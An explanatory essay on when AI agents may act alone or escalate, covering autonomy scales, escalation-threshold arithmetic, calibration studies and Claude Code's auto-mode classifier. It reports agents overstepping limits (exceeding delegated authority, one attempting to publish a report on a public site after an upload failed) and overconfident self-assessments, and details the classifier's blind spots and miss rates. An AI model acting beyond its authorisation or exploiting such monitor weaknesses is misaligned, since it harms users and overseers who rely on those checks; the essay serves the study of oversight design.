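# When an AI system may make an engineering decision alone, and when it must stop and ask

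## Autonomy levels, escalation and the cost of an error

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that can take actions such as running code, editing files, operating other programs and placing orders. Engineers now use agents to write and deploy software, choose equipment and adjust industrial plants while they are running. An agent's autonomy level is how much it may do before a person must approve the work, supervise it or be told about it. Escalation means stopping before an action to get stronger evidence or a person's decision. How much autonomy an agent should have and when it should escalate depend largely on the consequences of an error.

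### What an error costs

Two AI agents may be equally accurate, and may even run on the same language model, yet make errors that are not equally easy to undo. If an agent makes a bad edit to a file under version control, which keeps every earlier state of the file, a programmer can restore the old version with one command. If an agent chooses the wrong electrical submersible pump, a long motor-driven pump lowered deep into an oil well to lift the fluid, somebody has to bring in a rig, pull the pump out and run a new one in.

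Rollback cost is what undoing an action takes in money, time and lost data, and it is unlimited where nobody can undo the action. SLB (2017), an oilfield-services company, put the typical cost of replacing a pump in a field off Qatar at $3 million to $5 million. The rig alone cost $120,000 a day, and a well usually lost its production for several months until the rig came free. In Weatherford's *Reduced OPEX 16% and Workover Costs 75% within Failure-Prone, 100-Well ESP Asset*, which covers wells where gas kept ruining the motors, each replacement cost $35,000 and caused two weeks of downtime. Both companies were selling a remedy, and neither account involves AI, but the roughly hundredfold difference in replacement cost for the same kind of equipment suggests that rollback cost has to be estimated site by site.

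Blast radius is how many people, systems or products one wrong action affects before someone contains it. A bad edit affects nobody while it stays in a programmer's private copy, but it can affect many people once the software ships. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collected 695 documented incidents. In one, a coding agent from the company Lovable wrote an access check backwards, so that it admitted the people it should have blocked, and the fault went out unnoticed in more than 170 apps. A wrong pump affects only one well at first. In the Qatar field, though, the rig needed to replace a failed pump also drilled the new wells, so a failure often delayed those too. If an agent used the same wrong assumption in fifty pump designs, the blast radius would be fifty wells.

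Whoever bears the loss from an error, whether in money, injury or legal liability, is often not the person who set the autonomy level. If a software vendor lets its agent size pumps without review and a pump fails, the well's operator and any partners pay for the rig to replace it. *VAALCO acts on failed ESPs* (Musarra, 2016) reports that when pumps failed in VAALCO Energy's wells off Gabon, the company put its net share of the replacement cost at around $3.1 million.

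Combined with the chance of error, these quantities give an expected loss to weigh against the price of stopping to check.

Most of what agents do today is more like the file edit than the pump. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers nearly a million tool calls, single actions such as running a command, by agents built on the company's Claude models. About 0.8% of them, or roughly 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That figure is a poor guide to heavy engineering, because Claude itself classified the calls and nearly half of them came from software work, where actions are easiest to undo.

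### From one ladder to four

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) examined which parts of operating a remote underwater machine a computer should take over from a person. It set out ten levels of autonomy. At level one, the person does the whole job. At levels two to four, the computer offers options and then recommends one. At level five, it carries out its choice if the person approves, and at level six, it does so unless the person stops it in time. From levels seven to nine, it acts alone and tells the person less and less. At level ten, it also decides whether to do the job.

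The step from level five to level six matters most for escalation, because at level six the system goes ahead if the engineer doesn't respond, whereas at level five it doesn't act without a response.

A single scale of this kind, like the levels for self-driving cars, awkwardly gives one number to several different jobs. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore gives separate scores for gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and carrying out the decision, so a system can score high on one function and low on another.

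The pump agent shows why this is useful. It may read the well data, model the flow and select the pump without human help, but it installs nothing. On a single scale of autonomy, it could be rated low because people do all the physical work. But the rig crew follows the specification and is not expected to recalculate it, so having people install the pump provides no check on the agent's choice unless someone is assigned to review it. A person therefore has to approve the choice before the purchase order goes out, when reversing it only requires revising a document. After that, reversing it means cancelling an order, and once the pump is installed, it requires a rig.

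More human participation does not always improve performance, which also depends on where in the task people take part. In the experiment reported in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, performance was significantly worse when operators and the computer generated options together than when either did so alone. Automating the choice among options lowered workload and improved operators' awareness of the situation, but improved performance only slightly. The experiment used one laboratory control task, so it is better evidence that such effects exist than of how large they are elsewhere.

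Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that levels of automation predict anything useful for the design of highly automated systems. Their criticism is fair against anyone who expects to predict accidents from a level number. But a level does specify who is supposed to do what, and a reviewer needs to know that before asking who would have caught a given mistake.

### Autonomy as a design choice

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy, for agents built on language models, as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. It names each level of autonomy after the role left to the user.

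| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Helps on request; may suggest, but does not act uninvited | Plan and direct the whole job |
| L2 | Collaborator | Plans and works on its share alongside the user | Edit the plan or take over a task at any time |
| L3 | Consultant | Leads the planning and the work; asks for expertise and preferences | Comment, pause and request changes |
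| L4 | Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve or a consequential action | Approve, reject, supply a password |
| L5 | Observer | Does everything, including finding ways round obstacles | Read the logs and use an emergency off-switch |

They take one request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI, through all five levels with the same model, tools and computer, changing only the points at which the agent turns to the user. This supports their main claim that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step, or let a weak one run unattended on a narrow task. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which in practice means what an agent's tools let it do. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has little agency and a lot of autonomy.

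The scale in *Industrial Agentic AI* (2026) runs from "tool-assistance" to "self-evolving" factory agents and treats autonomy as part of an agent's capability level. Combining the two makes it seem that a better model should automatically get more freedom, however serious its errors would be. For this reason, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, use separate scales for capability and permission at ExxonMobil.

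Practice mostly supports Feng and colleagues. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) applied their levels to 30 deployed agents and found that a single product could range from L1 in ordinary chat to between L3 and L5 in its "deep research" mode. Anthropic found that the longest uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code, its coding agent, nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth across model releases, whereas improvements in capability alone should have produced jumps when new models came out.

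The proposed method for measuring autonomy fits the claim less well. Feng and colleagues would run an agent on a set of tasks with no help, then add user involvement step by step until it passes. An agent that passes alone counts as L5. This procedure measures the least help an agent needs, which is close to measuring capability, and does not determine how much supervision its owner should require.

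The five roles also leave out whether anyone can reverse what the agent has done. In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta (2026) argue that autonomy concerns who must authorise an action, while reversibility is a property of the action itself and depends on the tool and on how hard the action is to undo in practice. For example, a manager's approval of the pump order does not make the pump easier to remove once it is installed. Their scale of agency distinguishes agents that can only read outside records, agents that can write things that are easy to undo, such as a draft, and agents that can make commitments that are hard to undo, such as a payment or a final filing.

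As an agent's autonomy rises, people have fewer chances to correct its mistakes, so its reach has to shrink to what it can handle reliably alone. On this view, a read-only agent that monitors new legislation around the clock is acceptable, and so is a powerful one that acts only when a person triggers each step. The hard case is an agent with both great reach and great autonomy. Safin and Balta offer this as a qualitative sketch, without measurements to support it.

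EI2ROC, the mining control system described in *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (2026), applies much the same rule. For each class of situation, its owners can set each agent to suggest actions, act on approval or act automatically. The automatic setting covers only reversible actions that people have authorised beforehand; safety-critical or irreversible actions go to a human dispatcher. In the current prototype, however, only the configuration enforces these limits. The independent layer of safety rules that would catch a mistaken setting exists only in the reference design.

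### In the loop and on the loop

A human in the loop approves each action before it happens, while a human on the loop sets limits beforehand, watches, and can stop the system. The approver at L4 is in the loop for actions that need approval and on the loop for the rest. The observer at L5 is on the loop, and their only control is an off-switch.

As Claude Code users gain experience, they tend to approve fewer actions and interrupt more often. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share passed 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar span, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to around 9%. This looks like a change in how users supervise the agent and not simply neglect.

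Watching works only if a person can stop the system before it does damage, or if someone can repair the damage afterwards. Approval fails if the person stops reading and signs everything, a problem that Feng and colleagues leave open at L4. All 12 failure types in the incidents that Wang and colleagues collected occurred both where users were involved at each step and where agents worked largely alone, which gives some reason for caution about both arrangements. At higher autonomy, the harm could reach people who had never used the agent, or could be impossible to undo. These are publicly reported cases, so the counts cannot show which arrangement fails more often.

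### Three triggers for escalation

Some stops can be fixed in advance. At these stops, which Safin and Balta call checkpoints, the agent always pauses, however good its work looks. One obvious place for a checkpoint is before the pump order. Checkpoints at every step would cancel most of the benefit of using an agent, so the remaining stops have to be conditional. Each conditional stop needs a trigger, an observable condition that forces escalation, and three kinds of trigger recur in engineering.

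**Confidence outside its calibrated range.** An agent is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so nine in ten of the answers it gives at 90% confidence should be correct. Calibration holds only for the kind of cases on which it was measured. Suppose a pump-sizing agent has a good record on wells with little gas and now meets a very gassy one. It may still report 90% confidence, but its record no longer supports that number. The agent should ask for a well test or an engineer. This danger is ordinary, since Weatherford traced the repeated failures in its 100 wells to pumps misapplied in gassy conditions.

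When more evidence isn't available, the other remedy is to make the decision easier to reverse. The trade magazine World Oil describes an operator off West Africa that lacked reliable reservoir data for sizing its first pump. The article is about a pump that a crew can pull and replace on a wire, without a rig, so a wrong first guess matters much less. Wells fitted with it returned to production in about 36 hours.

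A **coverage gap** is a situation that could arise in use but that no test, proof or trial has examined. For example, a controller for a tank's inlet valve may have passed its tests for opening, closing and jamming, but nobody has tested a power cut with the valve half open. An agent about to install that controller should stop, even if every existing test passed and the agent is highly confident. Finding the gap requires comparing a list of the conditions the plant could encounter with a list of those someone has tested. This comparison will miss any condition that nobody thought to put on the first list.

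A **security boundary** separates what someone authorised the system to touch from everything else, such as other people's data, credentials or live systems. For example, an agent repairing a failing software test might need records from the live customer database and find an administrator's password in a nearby settings file. Using the password would probably work, but the agent should stop, because being right about the repair does not give it permission to enter the database. In Anthropic's sample, requests for missing credentials or access made up 12% of the times Claude Code stopped on its own. But Wang and colleagues found agents going beyond what users understood they had delegated in 261 of 695 incidents, a category that extends beyond security and includes an agent that was asked to find cheap eggs and bought them. Unlike doubtful confidence, a security boundary can be written down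 beforehand, so software outside the agent can enforce it, most simply by keeping the password out of the agent's reach.

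## How an escalation threshold is calculated

The escalation threshold is the chance of error above which going ahead does more harm, on average, than stopping to ask. An agent needs a threshold because it would be useless if it escalated every doubt and dangerous if it never escalated.

### The basic rule

Let p be the probability that a proposed action is wrong, and let L be the loss if it is, including the resources needed to roll it back and the harm to everyone it affects. If the agent acts alone, the expected loss is pL.

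Let c be the loss from holding a review, and r the reviewer's catch rate, the share of wrong actions that the reviewer stops. An agent that always asks incurs c every time. It also incurs the loss L whenever the action is wrong and the reviewer misses it, which happens with probability p(1 − r). The expected loss from asking is therefore c + p(1 − r)L.

Asking is cheaper when c + p(1 − r)L < pL. Subtracting p(1 − r)L from both sides leaves c < prL, so the agent should ask when

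p > c / (rL)

Suppose a review costs $50 and catches 80% of errors. For a reversible software change that would cost $500 to fix, the threshold is 50 / (0.8 × 500), or 12.5%. For an irreversible action that would lose $2 million, it is 50 / (0.8 × 2,000,000), or about 0.003%, which is one in 32,000. An agent with a 5% chance of error should therefore make the software change alone and ask before taking the irreversible action.

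The cost of review, c, is the easiest of these numbers to estimate. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a paper on content moderation, calculates it by multiplying the reviewers' time by their hourly rate. In heavy industry, c should also include the cost of waiting and of good work that a reviewer wrongly blocks.

The catch rate, r, is harder to estimate because it depends on the kind of error as well as on the reviewer. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that review should go first to outputs whose errors a reviewer can do something about, not simply to the riskiest outputs. For example, if a reviewer cannot see the well data, r is close to zero for a wrongly sized pump and the threshold rises above 100%, which means the review is not worth its $50 cost however risky the pump is.

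Review also leaves substantial risk when the stakes are high. At a 1% chance of error, the $2 million action has an expected cost of $20,000 without review and $4,050 with it. Nearly all of that $4,050 comes from errors the reviewer misses. Raising the catch rate from 80% to 90% would save another $2,000, forty times the price of the review.

### Chow's reject option and learning to defer

C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, developed this idea in 1957 while working on machines that read numerals printed in magnetic ink on business documents. Such a machine could reject a smudged character instead of guessing. Chow assigned the highest cost to a misreading, a lower cost to a rejection and the lowest to a correct reading, and showed that the overall cost is lowest when the machine rejects a character if the probability of its best guess falls below a fixed cutoff. Agrawala's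 collection *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints the 1957 paper and its 1970 sequel, which gives the cutoff in its simplest form. If a correct reading costs nothing, the machine should reject when the chance of error exceeds the cost of a rejection divided by the cost of an error. This is the rule above with a perfect reviewer, c/L, and it would put the threshold for the $500 change at 10%.

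Chow also proved that the threshold is the rate at which additional rejections remove errors. Near a threshold of 10%, ten more rejections remove one error, and near 1%, it takes a hundred, so the last few errors take the most rejections to remove.

Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to rejection, regardless of how accurate the person who takes over is. Research on "learning to defer", which *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) traces to Madras and colleagues in 2018, also accounts for the expert's mistakes. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Mozannar and Sontag train a model together with a second function that decides whether the model or the expert should answer, so that the model's training can focus on cases where the expert is weak. If only accuracy matters, the best policy is to hand over a case when the expert is less likely than the model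 to get it wrong.

The agent should hand a decision to the expert when p > e + c/L, where p is the agent's chance of error, e is the expert's chance of error, c is the price of the expert's time, and L is the loss from an error. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives a threshold of the same form for a small language model that can pass its work to a larger one.

The two formulas differ because a reviewer checks the agent's answer, whereas an expert in this sense replaces it. If the expert is wrong 20% of the time, the threshold is 30% for the $500 change and just over 20% for the $2 million action. The second figure is far above one in 32,000 because handing a job to someone who does it worse doesn't help, however much is at stake. An owner who writes "escalate to an engineer" into an agent's instructions must therefore say whether the engineer will check the work or redo it.

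### Running another test first

An agent often has a third choice, to gather more evidence before acting. If a further test costs t and catches a share q of errors, testing and then acting has an expected cost of t + p(1 − q)L. This beats acting at once when p > t / (qL). If the test costs less than a review but catches fewer errors, it also beats a review when p < (c − t) / ((r − q)L).

Suppose an automatic test costs $5 and catches half of all errors. For the $500 change, an agent that can choose only one option should act at once if the chance of error is below 2%, run the test if it is between 2% and 30%, and ask a person if it is above 30%.

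The system can also run the test first and ask a reviewer only if the risk is still above the threshold. Passing the test lowers the chance of error from p to p(1 − q) / (1 − pq). A change that started at 20% drops to about 11%, below the 12.5% threshold, and can go ahead. One that started at 30% drops to about 18% and still needs a reviewer. This calculation is somewhat optimistic about the reviewer, because it assumes that they catch 80% of the errors that got past the test, and those errors may well be subtle.

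Evidence is worth gathering only if it could change what the agent does. Shaikh compares the option to wait for evidence to an option on a share, which has value even if nobody can predict which way the share price will move. The option to wait likewise has value even though new evidence, on average, leaves a well-calibrated estimate where it was.

### Why irreversible actions get fixed rules

A threshold of one in 32,000 is easy to calculate, but using it requires someone to show that the agent's error rate is below it, which is very hard.

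The rule of three gives the number of error-free trials needed. If an agent completes n independent trials without an error, its error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This is because an agent with error rate p has probability (1 − p)ⁿ of completing n trials without an error, which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. The reversible change therefore needs 3 / 0.125 = 24 error-free trials, and the irreversible action needs 3 / 0.00003125 = 96,000.

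A single error in those trials raises the requirement to about 152,000. The trials also have to resemble the cases the agent will meet in use, and, strictly, the count must restart with each new version of the model. Installing 96,000 pumps to qualify a pump-sizing agent is impractical. A simulator could run that many trials, but it would leave a coverage gap wherever it differs from a real well.

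If an agent gives a decision a confidence score of 99.997%, somebody still has to check that decisions with that score are right 99.997% of the time. That takes about as many cases as measuring the agent's error rate without the score.

A fixed rule, such as "a person approves every pump order", needs no estimate of p. At worst, a review turns out to be unnecessary, so the rule costs at most $50 more per action than the best possible policy, which is small compared with a possible loss of $2 million. If irreversible actions are so frequent that the reviews become a burden, making the actions reversible, for example by keeping a backup, is usually better than trusting the score.

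### When somebody else pays for the error

So far, L has been the whole loss. Someone who sets an agent's threshold but bears only a share s of the loss will sensibly, from their own point of view, use sL instead. Their private threshold is

p > c / (rsL)

If a software vendor pays for reviews but bears a tenth of the loss, its threshold for the $500 change is 50 / (0.8 × 0.1 × 500), or 125%. The chance of error can't exceed 100%, so the vendor's agent never escalates the change, even when an error is certain.

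At a 50% chance of error, acting alone costs the vendor $25 on average and asking costs it $55. Not asking therefore saves the vendor $30 but raises everyone else's expected loss by $180.

The decider stops escalating altogether once its share of the loss falls to c / (rL), which is 12.5% in this example. For the $2 million action, bearing only a tenth of the loss raises the vendor's threshold from about 0.003% to about 0.03%, so the vendor would still ask in almost any realistic case. Shifting losses to others therefore most harms decisions where an error would have a moderate cost, and agents make these decisions most often.

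Conversely, if the customer's staff do the reviewing and the vendor bears the loss, the vendor has a reason to escalate far too much. Either problem goes away if whoever sets the threshold must count the full loss and the full cost of review, or if a contract makes them pay both.

### Calibration and unfamiliar cases

The rule requires a value for p. An agent's own stated confidence can supply that value only if the agent is calibrated.

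Researchers usually measure calibration by grouping answers by stated confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were correct. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error, and zero is perfect. Ranking, the ability to give successes higher scores than failures, is a separate skill usually measured by AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Good ranking is enough for a team that wants to review the most doubtful tenth of an agent's work, but a threshold such as 12.5% needs calibration.

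*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that a constant bias in an agent's confidence moves its effective threshold by the same amount. For example, an agent with a 12.5% threshold that overstates its chance of being right by ten percentage points does not ask until its real chance of error reaches 22.5%. The paper also proves that expected loss rises with the size of the bias, whether the agent is overconfident or underconfident.

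Calibration fails on unfamiliar inputs, such as very gassy wells for the pump-sizing agent, because it is an average over a particular mix of cases. Suppose the agent reports 90% confidence on each of a thousand wells. It is right on 95% of the 900 wells with little gas and 45% of the 100 gassy ones. That makes it right on 900 of the 1,000 wells, so it is perfectly calibrated overall. In a field where every well is gassy, it would be wrong more often than right. Recalibrating the scores on the original wells would not help, because their average confidence already matches the agent's accuracy.

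Conformal prediction offers a firmer guarantee by producing a set of possible answers instead of one answer with a score. The developer takes past cases that were not used to train the model, measures how badly the right answer fitted the model's prediction in each, and finds a cutoff that about 90% of them meet. For a new case, the set contains every answer that meets the cutoff. It will include the right answer at least 90% of the time, for any model and any number of past cases. An agent can act when the set contains exactly one answer and ask otherwise.

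The guarantee assumes the new case is exchangeable with the past ones, which roughly means that it comes from the same source and could have appeared anywhere among them. For example, the first well in a gassy field is not exchangeable with earlier wells drilled elsewhere.

The 90% also applies to all cases combined, not specifically to those where the agent acts alone. If 70 of every 100 sets contain a single answer, and all ten sets that miss the correct answer are among them, the agent is wrong in 14% of the cases it handles alone. For an error rate of one in 32,000, the method needs at least 31,999 past cases before it can exclude any answer.

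### How well agents' confidence predicts their errors

Recent models are reasonably calibrated when they answer questions. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had a calibration error of 0.069 and GPT-5 Standard had 0.067, compared with 0.053 for the one human tester. Errors of that size are tolerable for the reversible change, but they are more than 2,000 times the threshold for the irreversible one.

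On long tasks, the results are much worse. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents 100 difficult programming tasks. A second agent built on the same model then inspected each finished patch and estimated the chance it was correct. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) asked a model to rate its chances of solving each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis, then compared the ratings with what it solved.

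| Model and task | Mean stated chance of success | Actual success | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, programming | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, programming | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, programming | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |
| Frontier model, open conjectures | 62% | 10% | 0.71 |

Gemini's estimates of the chance that a patch was correct were mostly near 100%, but only about 20% of the patches with such estimates were correct. Under the 12.5% rule, those patches would go out without review. If a wrong patch costs $500, each of them would cost $400 on average, compared with $130 with a review.

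Correcting the scores afterwards can fix their calibration but not their ranking. For GPT-5.2-Codex, a standard statistical correction brought the calibration error down to 0.01. The ranking remained barely better than chance, so the corrected scores are little help in identifying bad patches. Since about two thirds of the patches are bad, the rule would send nearly all of them to a reviewer. On the conjectures, the model's ranking was useful even though its probabilities were not. It solved three of the eight problems it rated between 80% and 89%, and about one in twenty of those it rated below 70%.

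More capable models are not reliably better calibrated. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) compared a frontier model with a much smaller one on the same questions. The frontier model succeeded more often (72% against 66%), but its calibration error was twice as large. Tools can also worsen calibration. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that web search and similar sources of noisy evidence systematically make agents overconfident.

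Taking the estimate of failure risk from outside the agent looks promising. In *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026), a coding agent's stated confidence predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.57, while a small separate model trained to imitate the agent reached 0.77. The separate model ranks failure risk much better, but its output is still not a calibrated probability, and letting it veto actions slightly lowered task success.

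The other remedy is training on outcomes. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small agent for confidence that matched whether it eventually finished the task, which cut its calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12. The agent was worse at telling a successful attempt from a failing one at the same task, and mainly learned to recognise which tasks it would fail. Recognising those tasks is still useful for escalation, because handing over a task before starting it wastes the least work.

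Agents also need to apply the threshold once they have an estimate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told eight models what accuracy to expect in each case and recorded when they escalated. GPT-5-mini tended to go ahead once accuracy passed about 53%, while four other models tended to escalate unless it was at least 91%. Neither size nor model family explained the differences. When the researchers told Qwen3.5-9B that an error cost four times as much as a review, it chose the option with the lower expected cost 64% of the time, or 79% with extended reasoning switched on. Training it to write out the calculation raised this to almost 100% when it was given the accuracy. Without that figure, it made one up, and its score fell to about 84%. Ordinary software can do the multiplication, so the effort should go into estimating p.

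### What to do when p and L are unknown

One objection to this calculation is that it needs numbers nobody has. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which are impossible to know in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule stops being optimal once the estimates contain errors. The loss can be even harder to estimate, especially for an accident that has never happened. Minimising the average loss may also be the wrong goal. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) argues that expected performance is a weak guide in high-stakes operations, because rare conditions can account for most of the harm to society.

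These are good reasons to distrust a threshold quoted to three decimal places, but the rule can work with much rougher inputs, because the agent only has to know whether its chance of error is above or below the threshold. If the loss from a change is between $200 and $5,000, the threshold is between 31% and 1.25%. Anywhere in that range, an agent with a 0.5% chance of error can act and one with a 40% chance should ask. A better estimate of the loss is needed only when the chance of error is between 1.25% and 31%.

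Owners can also set a separate threshold for each category of work. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* recommends roughly this, because a threshold for each class gave a better trade-off between errors and rejections than a single one. An engineering firm might use one limit for documentation, another for test code and a third for anything that affects a live plant. This also helps with calibration, because the firm can check the agent's record in each category and would notice that it does badly on gassy wells.

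When stakes are high, it is safer to use the highest p and L that the evidence cannot rule out. After 200 error-free trials, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.5% for p. If a review costs $50 and catches 80% of errors, the agent may then act alone when the possible loss is no more than about $4,200. This limit rises in proportion to the number of error-free trials and doesn't depend on the agent's stated confidence. Dai and colleagues go further and would judge a decision rule by its performance under the worst conditions within a chosen range, with hard constraints that the system cannot trade away.

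The weakness of worst-case rules is that the formula doesn't define the worst case, so someone has to choose it using their judgement about the plant and the people near it. If they include every disaster anyone can imagine, L has no upper limit and the agent may do nothing alone. But the rule gives no protection against any disaster they leave out.

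## Permission prompts and automatic checks in coding agents

In its original default mode, Claude Code asks the user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. In August 2026 Anthropic began replacing these requests with an automatic check, because users were approving almost all of them. Whether the change makes the agent safer depends on whether the check catches a larger share of unsafe actions than users did.

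### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published that August, put the figure at 97%. Anthropic reads this as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people who face too many requests stop reading them. A related habit, automation complacency, is watching a machine less closely because it usually works. It gets worse when the person is busy with something else.

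A high approval rate alone doesn't prove fatigue, because a careful reader would also approve 97 of every 100 commands if 97 were harmless. The steps users take to avoid the prompts are better evidence. By June 2026, about half the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered every program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off altogether.

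Prompts can also fail people who read them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. If the command runs a setup script, even an attentive user can't tell from the prompt what the script will do.

Developers who carefully review a coding agent's code seem about as likely as others to approve its actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among everyone else, a difference that could be chance. Developers who knew of a security incident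 or worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve without close review (70% against 43%), perhaps because heavy users hear of more incidents and face more prompts, though the association remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving actions without close review more than others did, for six of the seven kinds of action.

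The percentages come from volunteers describing their own habits, so they may not hold for developers in general. Designers can still use the finding that developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line lists of what changed in a file, less often waved through four of the most dangerous kinds of action, including destructive commands and changes to production settings.

### How auto mode decides

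Auto mode, which Anthropic introduced as an option in March 2026, sorts each action into one of three tiers.

1. Tools that can only read or search files always run. So do commands covered by a user's own narrow rules, but auto mode sets aside rules as broad as "any Python program".
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without a check, on the grounds that the user can review and undo them through version control.
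3. Everything else goes to a classifier, here a language model that decides whether to allow or block the action. This tier includes shell commands, web requests, outside services and files beyond the project folder.

The classifier works in two stages. It first answers only yes or no, under an instruction to block when in doubt. If the first answer is to block, the same model reviews the action again and reasons in writing before it decides. Most actions pass at the first stage, so the check is fast and uses little compute.

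The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one could lead the classifier to make a bad decision, and the output of the agent's tools, because a file or web page could contain planted instructions. Without that context, if the agent proposes to cancel a particular job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the job in a listing or made it up. By August, Anthropic had restored some facts that the agent's arguments cannot change, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

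More than twenty default rules define what to block, in four groups:

- destroying data or sending it outside, such as mass deletion of cloud storage;
- weakening security, such as turning off logging;
- crossing trust boundaries, such as searching for usable passwords;
- bypassing review or affecting other people, such as releasing software to live systems or changing jobs the agent didn't create.

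Most of these rules describe a security boundary. By default, the classifier trusts only the repository the user is working in, and the owner can add other systems to the trusted list. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt because the site was outside the boundary, and asked the user what to do.

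When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user. If no user is present, the program stops. This limit catches an agent that repeatedly attempts actions the classifier blocks, but a dangerous action that the classifier allows does not trigger it.

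### Real overreach and misjudged consent

Anthropic's March tests used 10,000 real actions by its own employees' agents to measure false alarms, and 52 real cases of overreach to measure misses. Overreach here means that an agent went beyond what the user had authorised while trying to help. The full check wrongly blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions and let through 17% of the overreach.

The second stage substantially lowers the false alarm rate and raises the miss rate. The first stage alone had a false alarm rate of 8.5% and a miss rate of 6.6%. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, adding the second stage prevents about 800 false alarms over 10,000 actions and lets through roughly one more dangerous action. That is a sensible trade for work on a programmer's own files. On a production system that customers are using, the extra miss could easily do more harm than 800 retries, and an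 owner might reasonably prefer the stricter first stage alone.

The 17% miss rate is also uncertain. It is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic drew the cases from actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, a user says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change awaiting review), and the agent decides to overwrite the code's shared history. The classifier classifies this as destructive but treats the request as permission. Sometimes it relies on the user's approval of a similar action earlier in the session. In both cases, it treats agreement to a task as agreement to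 an action with much wider effects. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

A person can settle this kind of doubt most easily. The user knows best whether "clean up" included the shared history, and can answer in seconds if the agent states the consequence when it asks. The developers that Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed seem to want such questions. Of these developers, 57% wanted the agent to pause when instructions were ambiguous, and 65% wanted it to pause before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

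### The August experiment

On August 14, 2026, auto mode became the starting mode for new sessions on most individual and team plans. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that by November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, although scripted runs and a configuration for health data still started with manual approval.

Anthropic's main evidence for the change was an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, whom it hired through a research vendor to work in an environment built for the experiment. The testers knew it only as a coding study, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

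The testers stopped the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that the classifier allowed. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed level.

These figures also give a rough idea of how much a human check would add to the classifier. The testers stopped six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, about 5%, so requiring approval from both would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943. The classifier had also caught most of the commands that the testers stopped.

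Fatigue could account for the fall from 17% to 5%, but it doesn't explain why testers who had seen few prompts still approved more than four in five dangerous commands. They may not have understood the commands, or they may have assumed that a test environment was safe. They also had nothing of their own to lose, whereas a developer whose own work is at risk has more reason to stop and knows better which folders matter. On the other hand, people often take more care when they know they are being evaluated, which may have improved the testers' results.

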